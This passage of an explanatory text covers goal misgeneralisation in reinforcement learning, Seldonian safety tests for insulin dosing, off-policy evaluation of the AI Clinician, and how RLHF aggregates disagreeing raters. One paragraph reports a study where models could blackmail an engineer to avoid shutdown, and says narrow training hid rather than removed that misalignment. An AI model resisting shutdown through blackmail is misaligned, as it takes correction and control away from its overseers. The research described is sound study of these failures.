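In some cases, nobody has specified what the right goal would be. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure if the designers wanted it to seek lines, but a success if they wanted it to seek yellow things. The training reward fits both goals, so a tester can't score the result until someone decides which is right.

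### More varied training

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. In their maze experiments, however, agents still relied on location when the cheese was placed at random within a small region in the top right corner, and they stopped only when the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and only a share α of training levels has the cheese away from the corner. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is 1%, the gap is at most 0.01. Training that stops within some tolerance ε of the best average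 may therefore settle on this policy whenever α ≤ ε.

The failure that the proof shows is possible also occurred in experiments. In two of three maze tasks, agents given ordinary training on random levels learned the wrong goal unless the right and wrong goals led to different behavior in at least about 10% of levels. In the third, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every task.

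Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training on the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is largest. A policy that always goes to the corner has large regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, even if that is rare. They also prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is within ε of the best average return for any mixture of the levels considered. This guarantee is a form of worst-case robustness, so it covers only those levels.

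Existing methods only approximate this ideal. The strongest version in the experiments worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but the researchers had given it the exact best return for every level. On a task with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that return. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in unusual levels and a way to find or create those levels. For example, a training program that can't move the cheese can't create levels that show whether its position matters.

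Later training may not erase a goal that an agent has already learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most learned one target and then another. Each agent then chose between two objects, for 276 different pairs. Preference scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences. Agents still favoured features of the first target after training on the second, even when the second target lacked them.

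Brown and Young can partly predict these preferences from an agent's training history. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. But the agents all had the same kind of network, with one random seed each, so the patterns may not hold for other networks or seeds. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem had favoured colour.

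### Evidence from language models

Language-model agents can also improve greatly within one environment and very little outside it. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its score on the harder WebShop tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. A developer who tested only on those harder tasks would have reported excellent generalisation. However, training on all the WebShop tasks raised the model's score there by 58 points but its scores in four other environments by an average of only 5. Training in BabyAI, a grid world, lowered its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Training on a mixture of environments gave better overall results.

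These are mostly failures of capability. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, offers a closer parallel to the moved coin. It tested models on fictional dilemmas in which they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas greatly reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. The team warns that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on a smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement on the test and better results on an audit. Most of these experiments used example conversations instead of RL, though the team reports similar effects with RL.

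The strongest evidence for varied training comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small share of conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, the resulting model did better than one trained with the same amount of computing. Even when these conversations were only about health, the model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. Many of the benchmarks measure related behaviour, so the 44 wins aren't independent, and the count doesn't show how large the improvements were. Still, the results are hard to explain if the model had only learned to handle the training scenarios.

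### Choosing a better test

Better tests could catch some of the failures that training does not prevent. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses separate test sets that probe the same cause of failure in new scenarios, another domain or another format. This is a sensible standard, but requiring only new scenarios can be too weak. New ordinary CoinRun levels would meet that requirement with every coin still at the end, so testers have to suspect that the coin's position matters before they can test its effect.

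The right change is harder to find when the reward comes from people's judgments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent rewarded by an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. The agent may learn to be honest or to predict what the evaluator will say, and both policies earn the same reward. They behave differently only in cases the evaluator gets wrong, and testers are most likely to be wrong in those cases too.

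Reading a policy can sometimes reveal the problem without having to guess which change to the environment will expose it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees that people can read. In a small grid world with a fixed goal, the tree contained rules that solved that one layout but did not make the agent look for the goal. Tests confirmed this when the goal was moved and the agent got stuck. Getting stuck is a capability failure under Langosco and colleagues' definition, so the example shows the value of readable policies better than it shows goal misgeneralisation. Brown and Young's maze agents use networks with 4.8 million parameters, which nobody can read as they would a small tree.

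## Insulin dosing with a limit on the probability of harm

Developers can also build a requirement into training, so that the algorithm returns a new policy only if the data give strong evidence that the policy meets the requirement. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed a general way to do this and tried it on simulated patients with diabetes.

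The usual way to discourage a harm is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward, as the hospital did when it deducted 10 points for a spill by its cart. Someone has to guess how large the penalty should be. Even a good guess may not prevent the harm, because an algorithm that learns from limited data sometimes returns a policy that is worse than the old one on every measure, including the penalised harm.

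### A guarantee about the algorithm

In the framework of Thomas and colleagues, the user defines a function g that measures harm, with any value above zero counting as unacceptable, and chooses a small probability δ. The designer's job is to produce a learning algorithm a that satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. If the evidence is too weak, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the user keeps the existing policy.

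The probability in this formula reflects chance in the data the algorithm receives. A given policy either meets the user's definition of harmful or doesn't, but misleading data can lead the algorithm to choose a harmful one. A δ of 5% therefore limits the chance of receiving a harmful policy, not the chance of harm on a given day. If 1,000 patients each run the algorithm on their own records, up to about 50 of them may receive a harmful policy, which will stay harmful until someone notices.

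The guarantee also counts "No Solution Found" as a safe result. If every policy available to the algorithm is harmful, it may still return one in up to 5% of runs, and every policy it returns will be harmful. So a patient who hears that the algorithm has found a new policy can't conclude that the policy is safe with 95% probability.

### Candidate selection and the safety test

Seldonian algorithms typically split the data into two parts. One that Thomas and colleagues designed for making predictions uses 20% of the data for candidate selection, which looks for a solution that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. The safety test uses the other 80% to calculate an upper limit on g. If the limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. The test needs separate data because the candidate that scores best out of many probably does so partly by luck.

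For the upper limit, a strict Seldonian algorithm can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of results within a known range. With m independent estimates in a range of width b, the average could understate the true value, so the test adds a margin of

b √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

Suppose a clinic wants to limit harm to 10% of days and has 1,000 independent days of records, each scored 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. With δ at 0.05, the margin is about 0.04, so the policy passes if harm occurred on no more than about 6% of the recorded days.

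Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for every possible distribution. Many algorithms replace it with Student's t-test, which gives a smaller margin but assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues call these algorithms quasi-Seldonian because their guarantee is only approximate. In defense of the t-test, Thomas and colleagues note that medical researchers also rely on it.

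The user can choose to limit many kinds of harm. In an experiment on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods for predicting university grades tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The difference was about 0.3 grade points, according to *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the research from UMass. Thomas and colleagues defined g as the size of this difference minus 0.05, and their quasi-Seldonian algorithm kept the difference within 0.05 grade points.

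### Judging a new policy from old records

The clinic assumed in its calculation that the 1,000 days came from the policy under test. In medicine, the data usually come from the old policy, because trying an unproven one could harm patients. Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform, and its basic method is importance sampling.

Suppose the old policy gave a low dose of insulin on 80% of days and a high dose on 20%. The new policy would reverse these proportions. Importance sampling multiplies each recorded result by the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded dose, divided by the probability that the old one would:

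| Recorded dose | Days | Days with harm | Weight | Weighted harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 800 | 16 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 4 |
| High | 200 | 20 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 80 |

The old policy caused harm on 3.6% of days. The weighted total is 84, so the estimate for the new policy is 8.4% of days. The patient would experience harm at that rate if the dose alone determined the risk.

When a record contains several decisions, the weights multiply. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the weight of a patient's history as

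w = ∏ₜ πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the recorded action in state sₜ, πₑ is the new policy and π_b the old one. With three doses a day, the largest weight in the example rises from 4 to 64.

Large weights make the safety test much harder to pass, because Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of the weighted results. If those results can range from 0 to 50, the margin for 1,000 days of records is about 1.9. This is far above the clinic's limit of 0.1, so the policy would fail even if no harm had ever occurred. Bringing the margin back to 0.04 would take 2.5 million days of records. Even the single-dose example, with a range of 4, can't pass because its margin is 0.15.

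Several methods can reduce this problem. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) describes truncation, which caps very large weighted values and gives a much tighter lower limit on a policy's performance if the cap is well chosen. Another method divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that the resulting estimate is biased but can vary much less, and that the bias disappears as the amount of data grows. Neither method can provide information about treatments that rarely appear in the records.

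### The insulin experiment

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to keep their blood sugar from rising too high. Too much insulin makes it fall too low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. A bolus calculator recommends the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

The right values of CF and CR differ from person to person. A lower CR means more insulin for the same meal.

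Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials of diabetes treatments. An imaginary doctor proposed a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Each day the simulated patient used settings drawn at random from those ranges and ate three meals of random size at random times. The algorithm could then choose from 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area.

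The main reward penalised departures from a blood sugar level of 108 mg/dL, twice as heavily below that level as above it. The safety constraint used only the penalty for levels below 108 and required, with δ = 0.05, that the new settings not increase it. A comparison algorithm estimated performance in the same way but had no safety constraint, so it chose the range with the highest predicted reward.

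In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned settings that increased low blood sugar. This is good evidence that its failure rate in this simulation was below about 1.5%, within the 5% limit. The comparison algorithm often returned such settings when it had little data, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar.

The safety requirement caused little delay. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return new settings frequently after about 75 days, roughly when the comparison algorithm became safe in 95% of trials. With five months of data, it always found an improvement. Its advantage was mainly in the early period, when it usually left the settings unchanged. A real patient using the comparison algorithm could not know when that period had ended.

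The algorithm chose between ranges of settings, so each day involved one random draw and the weights did not multiply over meals, which kept the statistics manageable. With these ranges, the method amounts to averaging the results from the days when the settings fell inside the candidate range, about 19 out of 75. Thomas and colleagues also used a simulation of a similar patient to reduce noise in the estimates. Without the simulation, the algorithm made harmful choices more often, but still well below 5% of the time.

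Because there were only 27 candidates, they tested all of them without splitting the data. They divided δ by 28 to account for testing the 27 candidates and the original settings. The t-test made the guarantee approximate, so the experiment supports the strict Seldonian guarantee only indirectly. Thomas and colleagues had found earlier that strict versions for RL often need large amounts of data.

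The constraint applies to what the algorithm returns and does not protect the patient while the algorithm gathers data. The doctor's original range included settings that frequently caused low blood sugar, and the simulated patient kept using them at random for weeks. Xu and colleagues treat safety during training and safety after release as separate requirements, and this experiment addressed only the second. A real trial would need other safeguards during the first 75 days.

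### Average costs and rare disasters

Many researchers on safe RL use a constrained MDP, which adds a cost to the ordinary model and limits its expected total:

maximise J(π) subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs at each step and d is the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei used this formulation in Safety Gym, a 2019 set of tasks in which simulated robots try to reach goals without running into hazards. A constrained MDP defines what a good policy is. It doesn't by itself say how sure anyone should be, from limited data, that a policy meets the limit, which is what the Seldonian framework adds.

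A limit on expected cost is a limit on an average, so it allows rare disasters. Suppose a clinic permits an average of 15 minutes of dangerously low blood sugar a day, and compares three invented policies:

| Policy | Average per day | Average on the worst 5% of days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes every day | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| A whole day, once in 96 days | 15 minutes | 300 minutes |
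| A whole day, once in 1,000 days | 1.4 minutes | 29 minutes |

All three policies meet the limit, though a whole day of dangerously low blood sugar could kill the patient. A limit on CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, does better. If the clinic allowed an average of at most 60 minutes of low blood sugar on the worst 5% of days, it would reject the second policy. It would still accept the third, which causes a whole day of low blood sugar about once every three years.

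The insulin experiment has the same weakness, because its constraint is also an average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) shares this weakness, since it applies a Seldonian safety test to the average harmfulness of a language model's responses. The Seldonian framework would also let the user limit how often harm occurs, for example by defining g as the share of days with a severe episode, minus 0.1%. However, even if no episode ever occurred, confirming this limit with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 days under the new policy using an exact calculation, and about 1.5 million days, or more than 4,000 years, using Hoeffding's inequality.

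Shielding uses a separate program to check each action before the system carries it out, and to block or replace any that break a rule. For example, an insulin pump's shield might block every dose while blood sugar is below 70 mg/dL. Shielding prevents some disasters without waiting for data, provided that the sensor is accurate and the rule covers the danger.

Writing an adequate rule can be difficult. The insulin experiment had a simple rule that kept both algorithms' settings within the doctor's range, yet the comparison algorithm still increased low blood sugar. Doses that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, so a shield for a real pump would have to track the insulin still active from earlier injections, which the simulated calculator did not do. Thomas and colleagues note that methods for keeping a system out of forbidden states need some prior knowledge of how the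 system behaves. Shields are therefore best for dangers that doctors already understand, and a statistical test can look for harm that nobody could express as a rule about single doses.

### The AI Clinician and the missing patients

The simulated patient's settings were random, so Thomas and colleagues knew the exact probability of each one. Hospital records don't include such probabilities. The best-known attempt to learn treatment from these records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed for sepsis patients in intensive care (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Sepsis is a harmful reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses.

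The system sorts each four-hour period of a patient's stay into one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of the two treatments. The reward is 100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 otherwise. Komorowski and colleagues calculated the policy with the highest expected return and, using weighted importance sampling, estimated that it would do better than the doctors had.

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already examined this kind of evaluation, using a very similar set-up and one of the same databases. The policy learned in their study recommended only one treatment in each state, so a patient's record had a non-zero weight only if the doctors had followed the recommendation at every step. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients met this condition.

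So few patients remain because the doctors' treatment has to match the policy's for the whole stay. If doctors agreed with a policy 70% of the time, independently at each of 13 decisions, only about 1% of the records would match throughout. The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 periods instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

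With one of the weighted estimators, never giving either treatment appeared to save the most lives, because the only patients whose care matched that policy were those whom doctors had judged well enough to go without. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same problem for a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Doctors almost never do that, so the calculation would exclude most of the patients who died, along with their negative rewards.

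Simpler checks can fail too. Some researchers plotted death rates against the difference between the dose a policy recommended and the dose the patient received, and found the fewest deaths where the two agreed. Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a random policy and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which is enough to produce this pattern.

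In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues applied this objection to the AI Clinician itself. They pointed out that in its published results, a policy of giving no drugs beat the doctors in most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues built. They argued that the evaluation gives almost no weight to hard cases in which the AI and the doctors differ, while the doctors' score includes every patient who died.

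In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug policy's score reflects only the healthiest patients, but said the AI policy could not have the same bias because it recommends higher vasopressor doses than doctors give on average. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had built their own model from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, so that model's odd recommendations proved nothing about the original.

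The second point is fair. The first rules out one bias, but it also implies that the method can give a clearly bad policy a high score, so other evidence is needed to show that the AI policy is good. Komorowski and colleagues offered two further pieces of evidence. Simulations from their model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, almost identical to the real 22.5%. But those simulations followed the doctors' treatments, so they are weak evidence of what would happen under different ones.

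They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This shows that the AI Clinician seldom recommends a treatment that doctors almost never use, but it is much weaker support for a whole course of treatment. If 5% of doctors choose the recommended treatment at each step, independently, one patient in 400 receives it at both of the first two steps, and one in 8,000 at all of the first three.

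The dispute matters for Seldonian algorithms because the AI Clinician's confidence limits came from the same family of high-confidence methods. Komorowski and colleagues used an approximate version based on resampling and acknowledged that its intervals may be biased. A confidence limit accounts for chance variation in the records, but hidden differences between treated and untreated patients can make it wrong no matter how many records there are. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistic can confirm that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They recommend staying close to what doctors already do, always examining how the weights are distributed, and making sure enough patients contribute to an estimate.

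None of this evidence shows whether patients live longer when doctors receive the AI's advice. In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for testing on new patients. The effect would also depend on whether doctors follow the advice, as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) points out. That paper studies how clinicians respond to recommendations based on the AI Clinician, and asks whether doctors with such a system can outperform doctors without one.

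### Stating the harm and relying on the past

Thomas and colleagues claim that users need to recognise harm but don't need to know what causes it. A medical researcher could look through blood sugar traces and mark the bad days. This is an advantage over penalties, since most doctors can identify a dangerous episode but few could say how many reward points to subtract for it.

The insulin experiment shows that harm is still harder to measure than to recognise. Its harm score grows with the square of how far blood sugar falls below 108 mg/dL, so one minute at 40, a dangerous level, counts about as much as 14 minutes at 90, which is well above the team's threshold of 70 for low blood sugar. New settings could therefore add a minute at 40 and satisfy the constraint by removing 15 minutes at 90. Thomas and colleagues also tested a constraint on the time spent at or below 70, which prevents this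 offset but treats a minute at 69 the same as a minute at 40.

The algorithm also increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. When the team constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial, because all 27 options would have either broken the new constraint or lowered the main reward. From a worse starting range, the original constraint led to less low and less high blood sugar. Whether a harm the user forgets gets better or worse may thus depend on the starting point. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address harms the user never considered. Even when the definition of harm is complete, the question of who should define it remains.

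The guarantee also assumes that future days resemble the recorded ones. A patient who takes up running or catches flu will respond differently to the same dose, and the simulation did not include physical activity. Thomas and colleagues list guarantees that tolerate small changes of this kind as future work. Until those exist, a clinic would have to keep monitoring patients and return to the old settings if their condition changed. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but can't regulate one that somebody else has trained, which is a problem for buyers.

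Frequent updates would help a policy adapt as a patient changes, but they weaken the overall guarantee, because δ limits the probability of harm in each run separately. A clinic that reran the algorithm every month with δ at 5% could guarantee only that the chance of at least one harmful change in a year was at most 60%. It could restore the 5% yearly limit by dividing δ by 12. With Hoeffding's inequality, each monthly test would then need about 1.8 times as much data for the same margin.

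## Human feedback and whose preferences are measured

Thomas and colleagues could define harm with a formula because blood sugar is a number. Nobody has a formula for how helpful a chatbot's answer is, but most people can read two answers and choose the one they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a reward. It is the most widely used attempt to express what people want as a number. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the companies that use RLHF.

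### From comparisons to a reward

A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a paid rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. They then use RL to train the language model to write answers that score highly.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))),

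where r(y) is the score of answer y. Equal scores mean an even split among raters, and a one-point lead means that 73% prefer the higher-scoring answer. If 60% of raters prefer y, the lead is about 0.41. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the sum of

log(1 + e^−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))

over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself and can't serve as a pass mark.

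The RL step then maximises

E[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the language model before this training and KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from it. The penalty limits over-optimisation, in which a model finds answers that the reward model overrates. A larger β weakens the penalty and lets the scores change the model's behaviour more.

Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the first. If β is 1, the best policy gives the first answer 60% of the time. If β is 10, it gives that answer 98% of the time, and the answer the other 40% prefer almost disappears. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) call this kind of narrowing "preference collapse".

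### Pooled raters and the Borda count

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one true score. But a 60% vote for one answer could mean that every rater is slightly unsure, or that 60% are certain of that answer and 40% are certain of the other. A standard reward model can't distinguish these cases, because developers train it on pooled choices that don't identify the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, which includes the rater's identity and the instructions they were following.

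Standard preference learning with hidden context provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

With three answers, this is equivalent to giving an answer 2 points when a rater ranks it first, 1 when second and 0 when last. Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A:

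| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points from the 60% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from the 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

B wins by 1.4 to 1.2, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. B's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than A's, so the reward model wrongly predicts that 58% of raters prefer B. More data would not correct this error. If β is 10 and the original model wrote A and B equally often, the trained model will write B about 21 times as often as A.

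This happens because, at the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, for a total of 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 1.4. Predicted wins increase with the score, so B has to score higher than A.

B therefore wins only because the language model happened to write C, an answer that nobody ranks first. Without C, A would have won. Near-copies also affect the result. Suppose the model writes four versions of B that raters like equally. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but each version of B now wins only 58%, because it wins just half of its comparisons with the other versions. Language models often write several paraphrases of one answer, so Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. One remedy gives less weight to answers that are similar to many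 others, but someone has to decide how similar is similar enough.

B is not obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. The Borda count tends to favour such compromises, which its critics call bland. But most developers did not set out to choose a compromise, and some accidentally reverse the result when they clean the data. If they record only the majority's choice for each pair, as Halpern and colleagues report that many do, the method ranks answers by the number of pairwise contests they win. A then comes first because it beats both B and C.

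Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. If more than a third of the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Conitzer and colleagues describe a similar problem with ratings out of 10. A rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3, and expects two others to each give it a 6, can lower the average from 5 to 4 by giving it a 0 instead. The median would be 6 either way.

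Real reward models have to generalise to answers nobody has rated, so they can't set each answer's score independently, and this adds another source of error. Ge and colleagues proved, as Halpern and colleagues explain, that a reward model based on a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. This can happen because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons may be wrong for that pair.

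### How much people care

Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American aid for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often.

Suppose the information lowers usefulness by one point for 80% of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20%. Usefulness rises by 9.2 points on average, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving the information out. Switching from the Borda count to majority voting would not help, because both give the same result here.

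Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has. They also show that standard preference learning ranks answers by average benefit when the hidden variation follows the same distribution for every answer, so disagreement is most harmful when an answer matters much more to some people than to others. Asking people how strongly they feel could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

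Collecting more information from each rater could help measure preferences. Under certain assumptions, researchers can infer the mix of preferences in a population if each rater makes two comparisons, but not if each makes only one. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strong their preference is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should estimate a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no label to show which criterion a rater had used. They then had the reward models score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful replies from a chatbot, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher.

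| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging answers by the low end of the range. When the same model used the average, it rated the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, worse than the standard model. The experiment tested only reward models, so it does not show how often a chatbot trained with them would give harmful answers.

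### Choosing the voting rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose a voting rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. Arrow's theorem, a central result in the field, rules out a perfect rule. With three or more options, any rule that always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair only by how people compare those two options must let one person's preferences override everyone else's.

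The choice of voting rule can change which option wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each produce a different ranking and a different winner.

In one proposal, a jury ranks several answers to each prompt, and a stated rule combines the rankings before the reward model is trained on them. In another, a model predicts how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, and developers combine the predictions for a representative sample of the population. The second approach would let developers correct for an unrepresentative group of raters, but only if the model can predict the views of people who are rare in its training data.

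Nash learning from human feedback does without scores altogether. It looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

max over π of the min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers an answer from π to one from π′. In the example with A, B and C, this policy always gives A. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy varies its answers. Halpern and colleagues report that when raters' choices closely follow their real interests, the method's worst-case loss of welfare is at most about half that of standard RLHF without the KL penalty. No rule that uses one comparison per rater can do much better in the worst case. It would still omit the Pell Grants, though, because most users prefer an answer without them.

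Even an excellent rule can only combine the views of the people who take part. Developers have often recruited raters through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, which aim to represent everyone affected.

### Evidence on disagreement

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental health safety, found that experts disagreed because they followed different clinical philosophies, which supports the view that much disagreement isn't noise. Averaging the experts' scores does not resolve such a dispute and may produce a standard that none of them accepts.

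*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' choices range from expressing stable views to reflecting no underlying preference. If 20 of 100 raters firmly prefer an answer and the other 80 choose at random, about 60 will choose it, the same vote as in the earlier cases.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues showing that the demographic mix of raters, the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement can change a model's behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that raters tend to find longer answers more helpful and that their standards can drift. Developers can check for drift by giving raters the same test questions at intervals.

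Some developers prefer to remove conflicting preferences instead of representing them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that mixing opposite preferences taught the models to rely on superficial features such as text formatting. Cleaner data with explicit criteria improved their scores on every benchmark tested. This is good evidence that unexplained conflicts make training harder, but only weak evidence that removing them serves users better, because a benchmark with one approved answer per question favours a model trained on consistent preferences.

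Pluralistic methods keep the conflict between raters and are meant to explain it. Developers can train a separate reward model for each group of raters, or a set of reward models that together reproduce the split in opinion. In the example, a chatbot could give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. This preserves the proportions, but each user still gets an answer at random. The chatbot could instead present both answers or adapt to the individual user, although Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may reinforce people's existing views.

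### Public input into model rules

Developers also write general rules for their models. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares answers using written principles, and its choices train the reward model. This makes the criteria easier to inspect, but someone still has to choose the principles.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project involving Anthropic, about 1,000 demographically representative members of the public drafted principles on an online platform called Polis, according to *Positive Alignment* (2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that a model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution.

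*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process offers no formal guarantees, and suggests treating the choice of principles as an election with several winners. Suppose 60% of people support one list of ten principles and 40% support another. If the ten most popular principles win, the majority gets all ten. A proportional rule would give the majority six and the minority four, though the combined list might contain contradictions.

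OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document and that the company changed it in response to some disagreements. OpenAI also published CoVal, a dataset in which about 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked answers and wrote their own criteria for a good one. With an average of about 53 people per country, an estimate of one country's opinion on a yes-or-no question could be off by 14 percentage points.

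*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but have not meaningfully adopted them. OpenAI's changes are a modest exception, although the company decided which ones to make. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes going further with publicly owned models, whose rules citizens would help to draft, test and revise repeatedly. It argues that because a company's rules have to work in every country, they aren't accountable to any particular one. Public support for a rule doesn't show that a model follows it, so compliance has to be tested separately.

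### Separate objectives or a single reward

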